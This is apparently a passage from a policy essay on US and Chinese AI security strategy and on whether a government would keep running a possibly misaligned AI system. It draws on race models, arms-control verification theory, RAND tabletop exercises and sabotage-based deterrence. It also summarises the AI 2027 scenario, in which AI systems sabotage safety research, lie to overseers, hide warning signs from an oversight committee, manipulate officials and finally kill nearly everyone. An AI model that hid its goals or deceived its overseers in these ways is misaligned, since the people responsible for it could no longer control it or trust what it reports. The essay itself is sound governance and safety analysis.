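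Biden's National Security Memorandum of 24 October 2024 went further both in protecting American AI and in testing it for dangers. It described a risk that adversaries would steal American AI or overtake it, and made foreign threats to American AI companies a leading concern for the intelligence agencies. It also made the AI Safety Institute, a new office in the Commerce Department, the companies' main contact for testing models before and after release. The National Security Agency was to run classified tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks, and the Energy Department was to do the same for nuclear weapons.

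The memorandum bound only government agencies, since testing was voluntary for companies and no office could stop a release. An accompanying framework barred agencies from using AI to remove humans from decisions about launching nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi agreed on the same principle in November, which was close to what the commission had recommended three years earlier.

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the first American export controls on the weights of AI models. Companies would have needed a licence to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to many countries, but models whose weights anyone could download were exempt. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, just before companies had to comply.

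### Washington rejects restraint in 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Abiri reports that the White House called the order's requirements "onerous" and a threat to American technological leadership. Officials still described China as the danger, but now described regulation as one too. The AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

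In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the AI summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". He also warned America's allies against working with authoritarian governments on AI. About 60 countries, including China, signed the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The American government gave no detailed reason. It had signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023, as had China, though Abiri notes that the declaration's only firm promise was to meet again.

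The Paris declaration was not binding and did not provide for inspections, so the US refusal to sign it is weak evidence of how Washington would answer a request concerning a dangerous system. The refusal does show that the administration was willing to disagree openly with most of its allies over AI.

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July. The plan described a race for global dominance and told agencies to remove rules that slowed AI down, consider a US state's AI laws when awarding federal money, and help American companies export complete AI systems to friendly countries. It also acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer, which makes AI unpredictable and so hard to use in defence. It therefore called for research into understanding and controlling AI systems, and asked the renamed institute to test frontier models for national-security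 risks.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025 that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies "to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". A month earlier, the General Assembly had set up a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI, neither of which has inspection powers.

Kratsios's speech was the closest any American official came before 2026 to announcing a general policy of shielding. He did not say what the government would do if a few states, acting outside the UN, presented evidence about a particular system. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention using an AI verification system. The administration was evidently willing to support international checks that it designed itself,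 at least on other technologies.

### AI in Chinese security policy by 2025

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, held its second study session on AI, following one in 2018. According to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi called for self-reliance in advanced chips and basic software. He also said that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges" and asked for new laws and systems to monitor the technology, warn of danger and respond to emergencies.

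Specialists disagreed about what the session meant. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of short comments on it, the analyst Paul Triolo wrote that Chinese leaders probably saw falling behind as an existential threat. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, thought the leaders expected to win through widespread use of AI rather than through a race to AGI. Helen Toner of Georgetown University noted that the official account mentioned neither AGI nor large language models. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, pointed out that the leadership had never before called AI's risks unprecedented.

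They also observed that Xi had not specified the risks. He may have meant loss of control or, just as easily, unrest, fraud or dependence on American chips. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", so an order to make AI *anquan* could mean protecting people from the system or protecting the state from its enemies.

The difference matters for shielding. If Triolo is right, Beijing would find it very hard to pause a leading model while American companies carried on. If Loke is right, Beijing could suspend one advanced model without giving up its main goal of using AI throughout the economy.

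In May the Chinese government issued a white paper on national security. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, says it was the first on the subject and notes that such papers are written for foreign as well as Chinese readers. *Artificial Intelligence and Authority* (2026) dates the "comprehensive securitization" of Chinese technology policy to 2012, five years before the AI plan. If that is correct, AI joined a long list of things the Party already treated as security matters, and we can infer less about AI from the label than we could in a country that used it sparingly.

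The security label brought some practical powers. The Wall Street Journal reported early in 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and founders to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. If the report is right, this was a mild form of withholding information.

In July China published a plan for international AI governance and proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. In October the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law to include support for AI research and closer monitoring of AI risks. By the end of the year Beijing was asking for international institutions that Washington had rejected, but had not offered to let foreigners inspect a Chinese model.

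### Abiri's argument against the race

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that both governments have persuaded themselves of a mistaken idea, which Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". It holds that a country should give up safety rules now to win the AI race, then deal with the dangers once it is ahead. If every country reasons this way, all of them lose the protection those rules gave.

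Abiri's American evidence includes the advice companies gave the White House, at its request, on the Action Plan in March 2025. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and said that state laws on AI could undermine national security. Google also cited national security in asking for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. The companies used the rivalry with China to argue against regulations that would have cost them money.

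Anthropic's submission fits the argument less well. Abiri quotes its request that the government "identify and eliminate regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment", but that passage was about federal agencies' use of AI and had little to do with rules for developers. Anthropic also used national security to argue for more oversight, asking the government to build up its ability to test any powerful AI system quickly.

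Abiri writes that the Regulation Sacrifice makes sense only if a country can turn a brief period of faster development into a lasting lead, regulation slows developers considerably, and being first adds more to the country's security than it takes away.

According to Stanford's AI Index, which Abiri cites, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one in a popular ranking fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek matched a leading OpenAI model after a training run that cost about $6 million, by Abiri's figures, though its total costs were probably much higher.

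These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The ranking records which answers people prefer, so it can miss differences on hard tasks. On one of the other tests Abiri cites, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year, but by then the best models were nearing the top of the scale, so their scores could not differ much. DeepSeek trained its model on H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 controls, so its success shows a loophole in those controls as much as a failure of export controls in general. Even so, Abiri is probably right that neither country can count on a lead of many years.

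A short lead might still be worth a lot if a country could use it to build the next system much faster or to disable a rival's defences. Abiri accepts that the sacrifice could be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits, but expects the rival to acquire the same dangerous abilities within months.

The claim that regulation need not slow companies much rests largely on research into environmental rules, and those findings may not apply to AI. On security, Abiri argues that deregulation makes cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, later spreads the ability to make biological weapons, and finally tempts states to deploy systems they cannot control.

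If Abiri is right, a government that kept a misaligned system running to stay ahead would be hurting itself. But a government can act on a mistaken belief for a long time, particularly when companies and politicians benefit from it. The evidence from China is also thinner, as Abiri acknowledges, because outsiders have to infer Beijing's reasons from public statements and rule changes.

### The case for letting security agencies handle it

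Other writers think the competition is real and that security agencies should have a larger role in AI safety. Foreign intelligence services try to steal technology, and a company cannot hold them off alone. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society, whose top priority was a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI. Governments can also share classified warnings with developers, vet their employees and pay for protection that no company would buy for itself.

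Several of the researchers work for security companies that could profit from these recommendations. They disclosed this, and RAND had reviewers without financial interests check the paper for bias. The ranking is still only the opinion of a fairly small group.

Some of the protection Gekker and colleagues want would also help against a misaligned system. Tamper-resistant hardware that prevents spies from copying a model could make it harder for the model to copy itself. They also recommend limits on what AI agents may do and research into how a system might attack the computers that run it. Security agencies already have cleared staff, secure buildings and experience with secrets too dangerous to publish, such as weapons designs that testers need to know about. A civilian regulator would take years to acquire these.

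However, the agencies have more experience with foreign enemies than with machines that pursue the wrong aims. Biden assigned the National Security Agency and the Energy Department to test whether a model could help someone attack a network or build a weapon. A model could do badly at both and still deceive its operators. An agency that uses a system for its own work also has a reason to play down the system's faults. And a laboratory that is secure against spies will usually be closed to foreign inspectors too, so other governments can find out less about a system as the agencies protect it better.

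Security agencies could probably make a developer adopt safety measures faster than anyone else in government could, if their leaders told them to. Much depends on those leaders. When Trump revoked the 2023 order, he ended developers' duty to report test results in a single day.

### How far the security framing went

Neither government treated AI purely as a matter of survival. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had made for China, and Nvidia expected to lose $8 billion in sales in one quarter. The administration reversed itself in July, and in August it agreed to let the sales go ahead in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell China a much better chip, the H200, for a 25 per cent share. Officials argued that such sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Even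 so, a government would be unlikely to take a commission on exports of something it regarded as equivalent to bomb material. Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20, partly to protect China's own chipmakers.

Companies in both countries also published their models. DeepSeek released the files of its best system in January 2025, and the White House encouraged American companies to publish theirs. Abiri reports that about two-thirds of the new foundation models released in 2023 were open source. A state cannot shield a published model from foreign experts, who can study it without the state's permission, and nobody can shut the model down, because the copies cannot be recalled. A government that feared theft or loss of control would have good reason to stop its companies from publishing their strongest models, but by the end of 2025 neither Washington nor Beijing had done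 so.

Bartley concludes that China has a hybrid system, in which the Party takes direct control of the technologies it considers most important, including chips and advanced computing, and leaves more freedom where growth matters most. *State, Society, and Market* (2025) also disputes the common view that Chinese AI governance is monolithic. A foreign government that wanted China to suspend a system might therefore find some support among Chinese regulators or companies, though they would have less freedom to voice it than their American counterparts.

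Some people in the United States rejected the argument outright. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years, and supporters said the country would otherwise lose the race to China. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. In September California required the developers of the largest models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, including some in which a developer loses control of a model. They must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using these models internally. The Chinese filing rules do not cover internal use. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order could not repeal them.

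## Models and scenarios of a state that keeps a suspect system running, 2013 to 2026

The policies of 2017 to 2025 give only hints of what a government would do if it learned that its best AI system might be misaligned. Researchers have studied the question using mathematical models, fictional scenarios and role-playing exercises. These help identify what a real decision would depend on, though they cannot predict it.

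### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each of which can go faster by taking fewer precautions. A government with a suspect system faces a similar temptation, because a rival may catch up while it looks for a fault.

In the model, each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. The team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

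The maximum *µ* determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When *µ* is large, the gaps in skill between teams are usually bigger than what a team could gain by taking fewer precautions, so few do. When *µ* is close to zero, the teams take no precautions.

Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice. In the first case, there are *n* teams and no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by about *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than a rival's win. But it would have won one race in *n* anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). With two teams, *µ* = 1 and full enmity, each team takes half of the possible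 precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

The results change when teams know more. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, since it has little other chance of winning. If everyone knows everything, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team. At full enmity, a leader that is ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of only 0.2. The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived give these chances of disaster:

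| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Importance of skill (*µ*) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More rivals usually make the race more dangerous, but they can make it safer when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent. This is because the best of five teams is likely to be strong, and strong teams do not need to take risks.

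Ignorance is always the safest of the three conditions in this model. Inspectors who revealed that the United States and China were nearly equal in capability might therefore make both less careful instead of calming their competition. However, the teams in the model can learn about each other's capability but not about each other's precautions. A government that could confirm that its rival was testing a system properly would have less reason to skip its own tests. Armstrong and his co-authors also point out that agreements could move the teams out of the equilibrium, and that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that agreements need.

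The model has one finish line, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Real developers release one AI system after another, and a company in second place could also lose control of its system. The model leaves out everyone outside the race, so it cannot represent a foreign government that has no AI of its own but would suffer from a disaster.

### When a host would switch the system off

The simple calculation below includes those outsiders. It uses invented numbers to illustrate how a host's interests can differ from everyone else's.

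A host state must decide whether to keep a suspect system running. Compared with switching it off, the host gains *V* if the system runs safely and loses *L* if it causes a catastrophe, which happens with probability *p*. The expected value of running the system is therefore (1 − *p*)*V* − *pL*. The host runs it when this value is positive, which means when *p* < *V*/(*V* + *L*).

If *V* is 10 and *L* is 90, the host's threshold is 10 per cent. If a catastrophe would also cause losses of 900 in other countries, someone who counted all the losses would switch the system off at any risk above 1 per cent. Between 1 and 10 per cent, the host benefits from running a system that the world as a whole would be better off without.

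Rivalry widens the gap. If the host also expects the system to keep it ahead of an enemy, *V* might rise to 30, which would raise the host's threshold to 25 per cent. If the extra 20 comes entirely at the enemy's expense, the world gains no more than before, and its threshold stays at 1 per cent.

| Whose losses count | Gain from running safely | Loss in a catastrophe | Switch off above |
|---|---|---|---|
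| The host's | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Everyone's | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| The host's, with a rival | 30 | 90 | 25% |

Other countries could pay the host to stop. At a risk of 5 per cent and with *V* at 10, running the system is worth 9.5 − 4.5 = 5 to the host, so any payment above 5 should persuade it to stop. The others expect to lose 5 per cent of 900, which is 45, so both sides would benefit from any price between 5 and 45. With *V* at 30, the host would want more than 24, which the others should still be willing to pay. The payment could be money, chips or a rival's agreement to suspend its own system.

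The chance that the rival's system will cause the same catastrophe anyway does not change the threshold, so it does not make stopping pointless. Suppose that chance is *q*, whatever the host does. If the rival's system causes the catastrophe, the host loses *L* whether its own system was on or off. The host's choice matters only in the remaining cases, so running the system is worth (1 − *q*) × [(1 − *p*)*V* − *pL*] more than switching it off. Multiplying by 1 − *q* makes the advantage smaller without changing its sign. If *q* is 20 per cent, the host in the example should accept a payment of 4 instead of 5.

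The objection is stronger if the host's choice affects the rival. A rival that no longer feared being overtaken might slow down and test more carefully, which would be a reason for the host to stop, but it might instead hurry to exploit the pause. If the host needs its system to defend against the rival's system, that need is part of *V* and raises the threshold.

### Why a worthwhile bargain can still fail

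Disagreement about the danger matters less when the outsiders are the more worried side. A host whose engineers were sure they had repaired the fault would put *p* at zero and ask for 10, still far below the 45 that a shutdown is worth to the outsiders. But if the outsiders also have doubts and put the risk at 1 per cent, a shutdown is worth only 9 to them, while a host with *V* at 30 would want almost 29.

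They might also suspect the host of exaggerating the danger to get paid, or worry that paying one host would encourage others to build dangerous systems. Because the expected loss of 45 is spread across many countries, each has a reason to wait for the others to pay.

Either side could also break the deal. The host could take the money and restart the system from a copy. The others could stop paying, much as the United States restored sanctions on Iran while Iran was complying with the 2015 agreement. If a rival offers restraint instead of money, the host has to trust a government that may become much stronger during the pause.

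In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) studied the closely related problem of how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. One obstacle, the "power-shift problem", is that a country makes the promise while others can still punish it, but would have to keep the promise after AI had made the country far stronger, when penalties that look heavy today might seem trivial. The other, the "type-shift problem", is that leaders change, and even the same leaders may want different things once they can dominate their rivals. Public promises would not help much, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country gained by it.

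Patell and Guest think reassurance is still possible despite these obstacles. It is far from clear that AI could give any state such a decisive advantage, and a rival that doubts this would need less reassurance. The promise may also have to last only until the rival catches up. Both points make a pause of a few months easier to agree on than a permanent ban.

Even governments that agreed on the danger and wanted to keep their promises would have to check on each other. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why this so often prevents agreement. They begin with a puzzle. Arms races are expensive, and both sides could save money by agreeing to stop, but such agreements are rare. The usual explanation is fear of secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman, who are political scientists, consider this incomplete, because a state could remove the fear by letting the other side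 look. Their model sets out what happens when it does. Applied to an agreement to keep an AI system switched off, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. The host could secretly restart the system, and the other state watches for this with its own satellites and spies.
2. If they would probably catch a restart quickly, cheating is not worth the risk, and the agreement works without inspectors.
3. If they would probably miss it, the host has to open up. There is some minimum chance of detection that would deter cheating, and the host must allow at least enough access to reach it. This is the transparency requirement.
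4. Access also reveals other things, such as weak points in the host's defences. Past a certain point, the inspecting state would do better by using what it had learned than by keeping the agreement. The host cannot safely allow more access than that, which is the security requirement.
5. An agreement is possible only if the least access that would deter cheating is no more than the most the host can safely allow.

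If the other state needs a 70 per cent chance of catching a restart, but the most access the host can safely allow would give it only 50 per cent, the two will not reach an agreement, even if both would be much better off with one. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether the host was cheating, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the host could allow more access.

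The trade-off is worse for anything small, quick to make and similar to civilian goods, because inspectors have to look in more places. It is also worse when the host keeps other secrets at the same site. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its forces because they might expose weaknesses. France would not accept broad limits without inspections, because it wanted to be sure Germany stayed weaker. The most successful agreements of the period limited large warships, which governments could count through ordinary espionage.

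Coe and Vaynman also argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections in the 1990s because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. They found the trade-off in Cold War negotiations too, but during the talks that led to the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, the two sides came to see it as much milder and agreed to inspections.

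An AI model is hard for inspectors to check because it is quick to copy, looks like other files and would probably run beside a defence ministry's other secrets. New verification methods may reduce what inspectors need to see. A large data centre, like a warship, is easier to monitor, because outsiders may be able to tell from its power use whether it is operating.

Their model assumes that monitoring can miss cheating but never raises a false alarm, which fits a suspect AI system poorly. A misaligned system might restart a copy of itself without the host's knowledge, or inspectors might mistake an ordinary software fault for an escape. The other state could then punish a host that had kept its word, and a host that expected this would have another reason to refuse.

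### The AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a fictional account of a government in almost exactly this position. They wrote it period by period, repeatedly asking what would happen next, and they call much of it guesswork.

In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain has built Agent-4 by September 2027. Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and about 300,000 copies of it work at roughly 50 times human speed. China's leading developer, DeepCent, is two months behind. Agent-4 is misaligned and is secretly planning to make its successor loyal to Agent-4.

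OpenBrain's researchers find two kinds of evidence that Agent-4 may be misaligned. When they add random noise to copies of it, the copies do better on some safety research, as if the original had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. Tools for examining its internal activity also show it processing ideas about deception and takeover during unrelated tasks. Each finding could have an innocent explanation. The safety team wants to go back to an older model until it understands what is happening, but the company's leaders hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is close behind.

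In October a whistleblower gives the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. European leaders accuse the United States of creating a rogue AI and hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join the demand. Until then Washington had shown its allies only outdated models. OpenBrain had promised to share models with Britain's AI safety institute before deploying them, but it counted only release outside the company as deployment, so the British knew nothing about Agent-4.

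The White House responds by setting up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain. Some researchers ask the committee to stop all use of Agent-4. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give up America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty, both of which they consider extreme and unlikely. The foreign demands have little influence on the debate.

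Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. The company makes some quick changes, the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5. In November a frightened Chinese leader offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause, and most Americans favour talks. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" The president agrees, and by 2030 the AI systems have killed nearly everyone.

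In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, partly because of public anger and partly because its members fear the system. OpenBrain first cuts the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate. Researchers then question the copies separately and catch them in contradictory lies, and the company shuts Agent-4 down. Its replacement is easier for humans to understand but speeds up research about 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. To protect its lead in the race, the government then takes over most of the computing power of OpenBrain's American competitors.

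The evidence and the rival are the same in both endings, which differ only because the committee votes differently. Both votes were written into the scenario, so it is not evidence of how likely either would be. It does suggest a practical alternative to running a system or switching it off. In the ending where the committee votes to slow down, it restricts the system before it has proof and gets the proof afterwards.

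The American reason for continuing also changes during the first ending. In October the committee is afraid of losing its lead. By November that fear is much weaker, because DeepCent has fallen three months behind and China is offering to stop, but the president refuses the offer. In the earlier calculation, the government still sees a large *V*, which now comes from the prospect of victory.

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, gives OpenBrain two American competitors only a month behind, because by early 2026 several real companies were contending for the lead. In a reply to a reader on the project's blog, the scenario's author said it also assumed a greater "wakeup" of the public and the government, with causes including a warning incident, job losses and wider experience of models close to the best available. The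 author still thought it plausible that people would not care until it was too late.

### Officials in role-playing exercises

Exercises have an advantage over written scenarios because the people who make the choices did not write the story. Smith and colleagues reported four RAND exercises on a rogue AI, each of which lasted two hours and needed no preparation. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government principals or staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Only the fourth exercise consisted entirely of government people. In the third, 9 of the 12 participants were junior analysts.

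Each exercise had two turns. Participants did not know who was behind the cyberattack until the second turn, set a week later, when they learned for certain that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried it out. The agents had also spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories, and nobody knew their goals.

Participants wanted a private channel to Beijing in place before any such crisis, to make cooperation with China easier. They were also ready to shut machines down, but doubted that they could. They did not know which ones were vulnerable or how to switch off some without switching off all of them, and much of the equipment belonged to private companies or came from abroad. The government would also need AI companies' help to study the agents, because most of the experts worked at those companies.

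In every exercise, though, at least some participants wanted plans for continuing AI research during the attack, because they expected to need AI to defend against AI. Participants also wanted ways to deter other states, including China, from taking advantage of the crisis. Officials could have both concerns about a suspect system at home, and might want to stop it but still insist on developing its successor.

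These findings are weak evidence of how officials would treat a useful American system that was only under suspicion, because the second turn removed all doubt about the cause. RAND continued the series, but *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) covers 26 later games about economic disruption.

RAND's European branch came closer to the question in work with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, to launch large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded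 the model's developer.

The ministers' earlier support for the company made it harder to act against it, because doing so meant admitting a failure of oversight and accepting the political and economic damage of opposing a "strategic asset". They also had no reliable way to assess the model themselves, so they depended on what the developer chose to tell them. Without an agreed definition of a national crisis, they spent time debating whether they were in one. In the second turn, a competitor published an equally capable model with few safeguards, and the ministers lost the leverage they had over a single company.

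FlowGPT did what criminals asked, so it was not misaligned, and the scenario included no foreign demand for a shutdown. But the officials were reluctant even though the model was causing visible harm. They would probably find it harder to act on a suspicion about a system that still appeared to work well.

### A system that threatens its own government

The best reason to doubt that a state would shield a misaligned system is that the system could overthrow the state's leaders, and even leaders who care about little else want to stay in power. In the earlier illustration, a government that valued its own survival enough to make *L* 990 would stop running the system at a risk of 1 per cent, the same threshold the world would want. Foreign governments would only have to convince it of the risk, without paying or threatening it.

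This objection is strong, and *AI 2027* partly supports it. The Chinese leader in the scenario offers concessions because researchers have made a frightening case about misalignment, and fear also influences the American committee in the slowdown ending. Once the RAND participants knew that an AI was attacking the country, they did not suggest protecting it for its strategic value. However, a government might still keep such a system running for several reasons.

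The evidence may be ambiguous. A leader who would stop at a 1 per cent risk will continue if advisers put the risk at half that, and nobody can measure such risks reliably. Retraining a system until it stops showing signs of deception may remove the deception or only teach the system to hide it, but the estimate of *p* falls either way. This ambiguity is a good explanation for why a government might ignore early warnings, but it would not explain ignoring an incident as clear as the one in the RAND exercises.

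Leaders may fear a rival as much as their own AI system if falling behind could also end their rule. With *L* at 990 and *V* at 330, the threshold is back at 25 per cent. Patell and Guest note that governments that expected a rival's AI to threaten their existence might even accept a risk of nuclear war to prevent it. A state willing to take that risk might also be willing to keep running a suspect AI system.

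This reply is convincing for a government slightly behind or slightly ahead of its rival, but much less so for one that has a long lead or whose rival offers to stop at the same time. It is weaker still because the United States and China would keep their nuclear forces during a pause. Abiri would add that racing without safeguards makes a country less secure anyway.

Officials deciding whether to shut a system down also have careers to protect. A shutdown immediately means lost capability and blame for having approved the system, and if it prevents a catastrophe, nobody will be able to prove it. An official who leaves the system running may never face a catastrophe, or may have left office by the time it comes. The European exercises are the best evidence for this, since the ministers there hesitated over a model that their own government had promoted. A change of leadership could help.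 De Klerk dismantled bombs that earlier South African governments had built, so he did not have to defend the decision to build them.

The government may also be taking advice from the suspect system. In the first ending of *AI 2027*, senior officials talk to Agent-5 for hours every day and would find losing access disabling. Agent-5 works out what evidence would alarm the oversight committee and makes sure none appears. It later persuades American commanders that China is building terrifying weapons, while China's AI persuades its own side of the same about the United States.

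That version requires an AI with superhuman powers of persuasion, whereas a real system might be excellent at research and poor at politics. But it could distort a decision without persuading anyone if officials already relied on it to summarise intelligence about the rival or monitor its own network for intrusions. Agent-4 runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity before anyone suspects it. A government can protect itself by consulting people and older models that the suspect system cannot influence, as the committee's researchers do in the second ending. This becomes harder as officials come to depend on the system, so a government is more likely to act in its own interest if the warning comes before its ministries start using the system.

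## Proposals for overcoming a refusal, 2025 to 2026

A government that has heard the warning may still keep the system running. Researchers have proposed that other states try to change its mind by threatening sabotage, offering inspections that reveal few secrets, or promising not to exploit an advantage in AI. Most of this work concerns the race to build stronger systems, so it only partly applies to a dispute over one suspect system already in use. The most difficult case would be a government that sincerely believes its system is safe and also has nuclear weapons and a Security Council veto.

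### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states may hold back from a dangerous AI project if they know that their rivals can wreck it. The three call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which neither superpower dared to strike first because the other could still destroy it. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco. Schmidt had chaired the American AI commission, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time.

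In their account, a state that sees a rival reaching for overwhelmingly powerful AI expects to suffer either way. If the rival keeps control of the system, it can dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. The threatened state therefore has good reason to interfere, and it can go about this in steps:

1. Espionage. It uses spies and hackers to find out what the rival is building.
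2. Covert sabotage. It quietly spoils the work, for example by tampering with a model during training.
3. Open cyberattack. It disables a data centre's power supply or cooling.
4. Physical attack. It bombs the data centre.
5. Wider hostilities. It threatens or attacks targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and his co-authors say they are describing a standoff that may soon exist, not recommending attacks. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, also think the standoff may come about by default. They write that it would be stable only if each side can see and disrupt the other's projects, and that governments could improve their ability to do both.

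Detecting the projects may be the harder part. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a bid for dominance in AI could look like ordinary business. Satellite photographs of a data centre don't show what its chips are doing, and a company's biggest advance might be in software. A state could therefore miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. The victim could also mistake sabotage of a training run for an engineering failure, or the reverse.

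Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that deterrence works only if each government believes that pressing ahead carries a substantial risk of sabotage or war. They also expect deterrence to be temporary, because chips and algorithms will keep improving, and they find eventual escalation quite plausible if the rivals go on threatening each other. But they do not consider a race safer, because racing also makes escalation more likely, and deterrence would at least give researchers more time to solve technical problems.

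The weight the theory deserves depends partly on how likely states are to attack at all. Patell and Guest note that researchers disagree widely about this, with Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end.

A threat, unlike an argument, can work even if the host does not accept that its system is misaligned. The host only has to expect the damage from sabotage to outweigh the benefit of running the system. However, a host that was certain its system was safe would probably regard foreign worries as a pretext. It might move copies of the model to better-protected sites, which would make the system harder to stop if it did turn out to be misaligned.

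The Security Council veto offers little protection against sabotage, which doesn't require the Council's approval. Nuclear weapons offer much more protection, because a missile strike on a nuclear-armed state's data centre, unlike the attacks on Osirak and Iran, might start a nuclear war. The most escalatory threats against such a host are therefore hard to believe. Threats of covert sabotage and cyberattacks are more believable, but the host could recover from such attacks more easily.

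### A treaty that authorises force

Hendrycks and his co-authors expect treaties with no force behind them to fail. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted one that authorises force. It aims to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every intellectual task, which the institute thinks could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt the development of superintelligence, potentially for decades.

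The draft would ban training a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a hundredth of the threshold at which Biden's 2023 order required companies to report. Training runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

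The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, and both would have to agree to any decision it made. A state that suspected a violation would first notify the other government, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation was unsatisfactory, the Council could order a challenge inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. If the Council then found a violation, it could demand closer monitoring, make the host give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force.

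The draft models its inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention but nearly reverses the voting rule. Under the Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless the OPCW's council votes to stop it, whereas the draft requires both the United States and China to approve each inspection, so either could block one of its own data centres.

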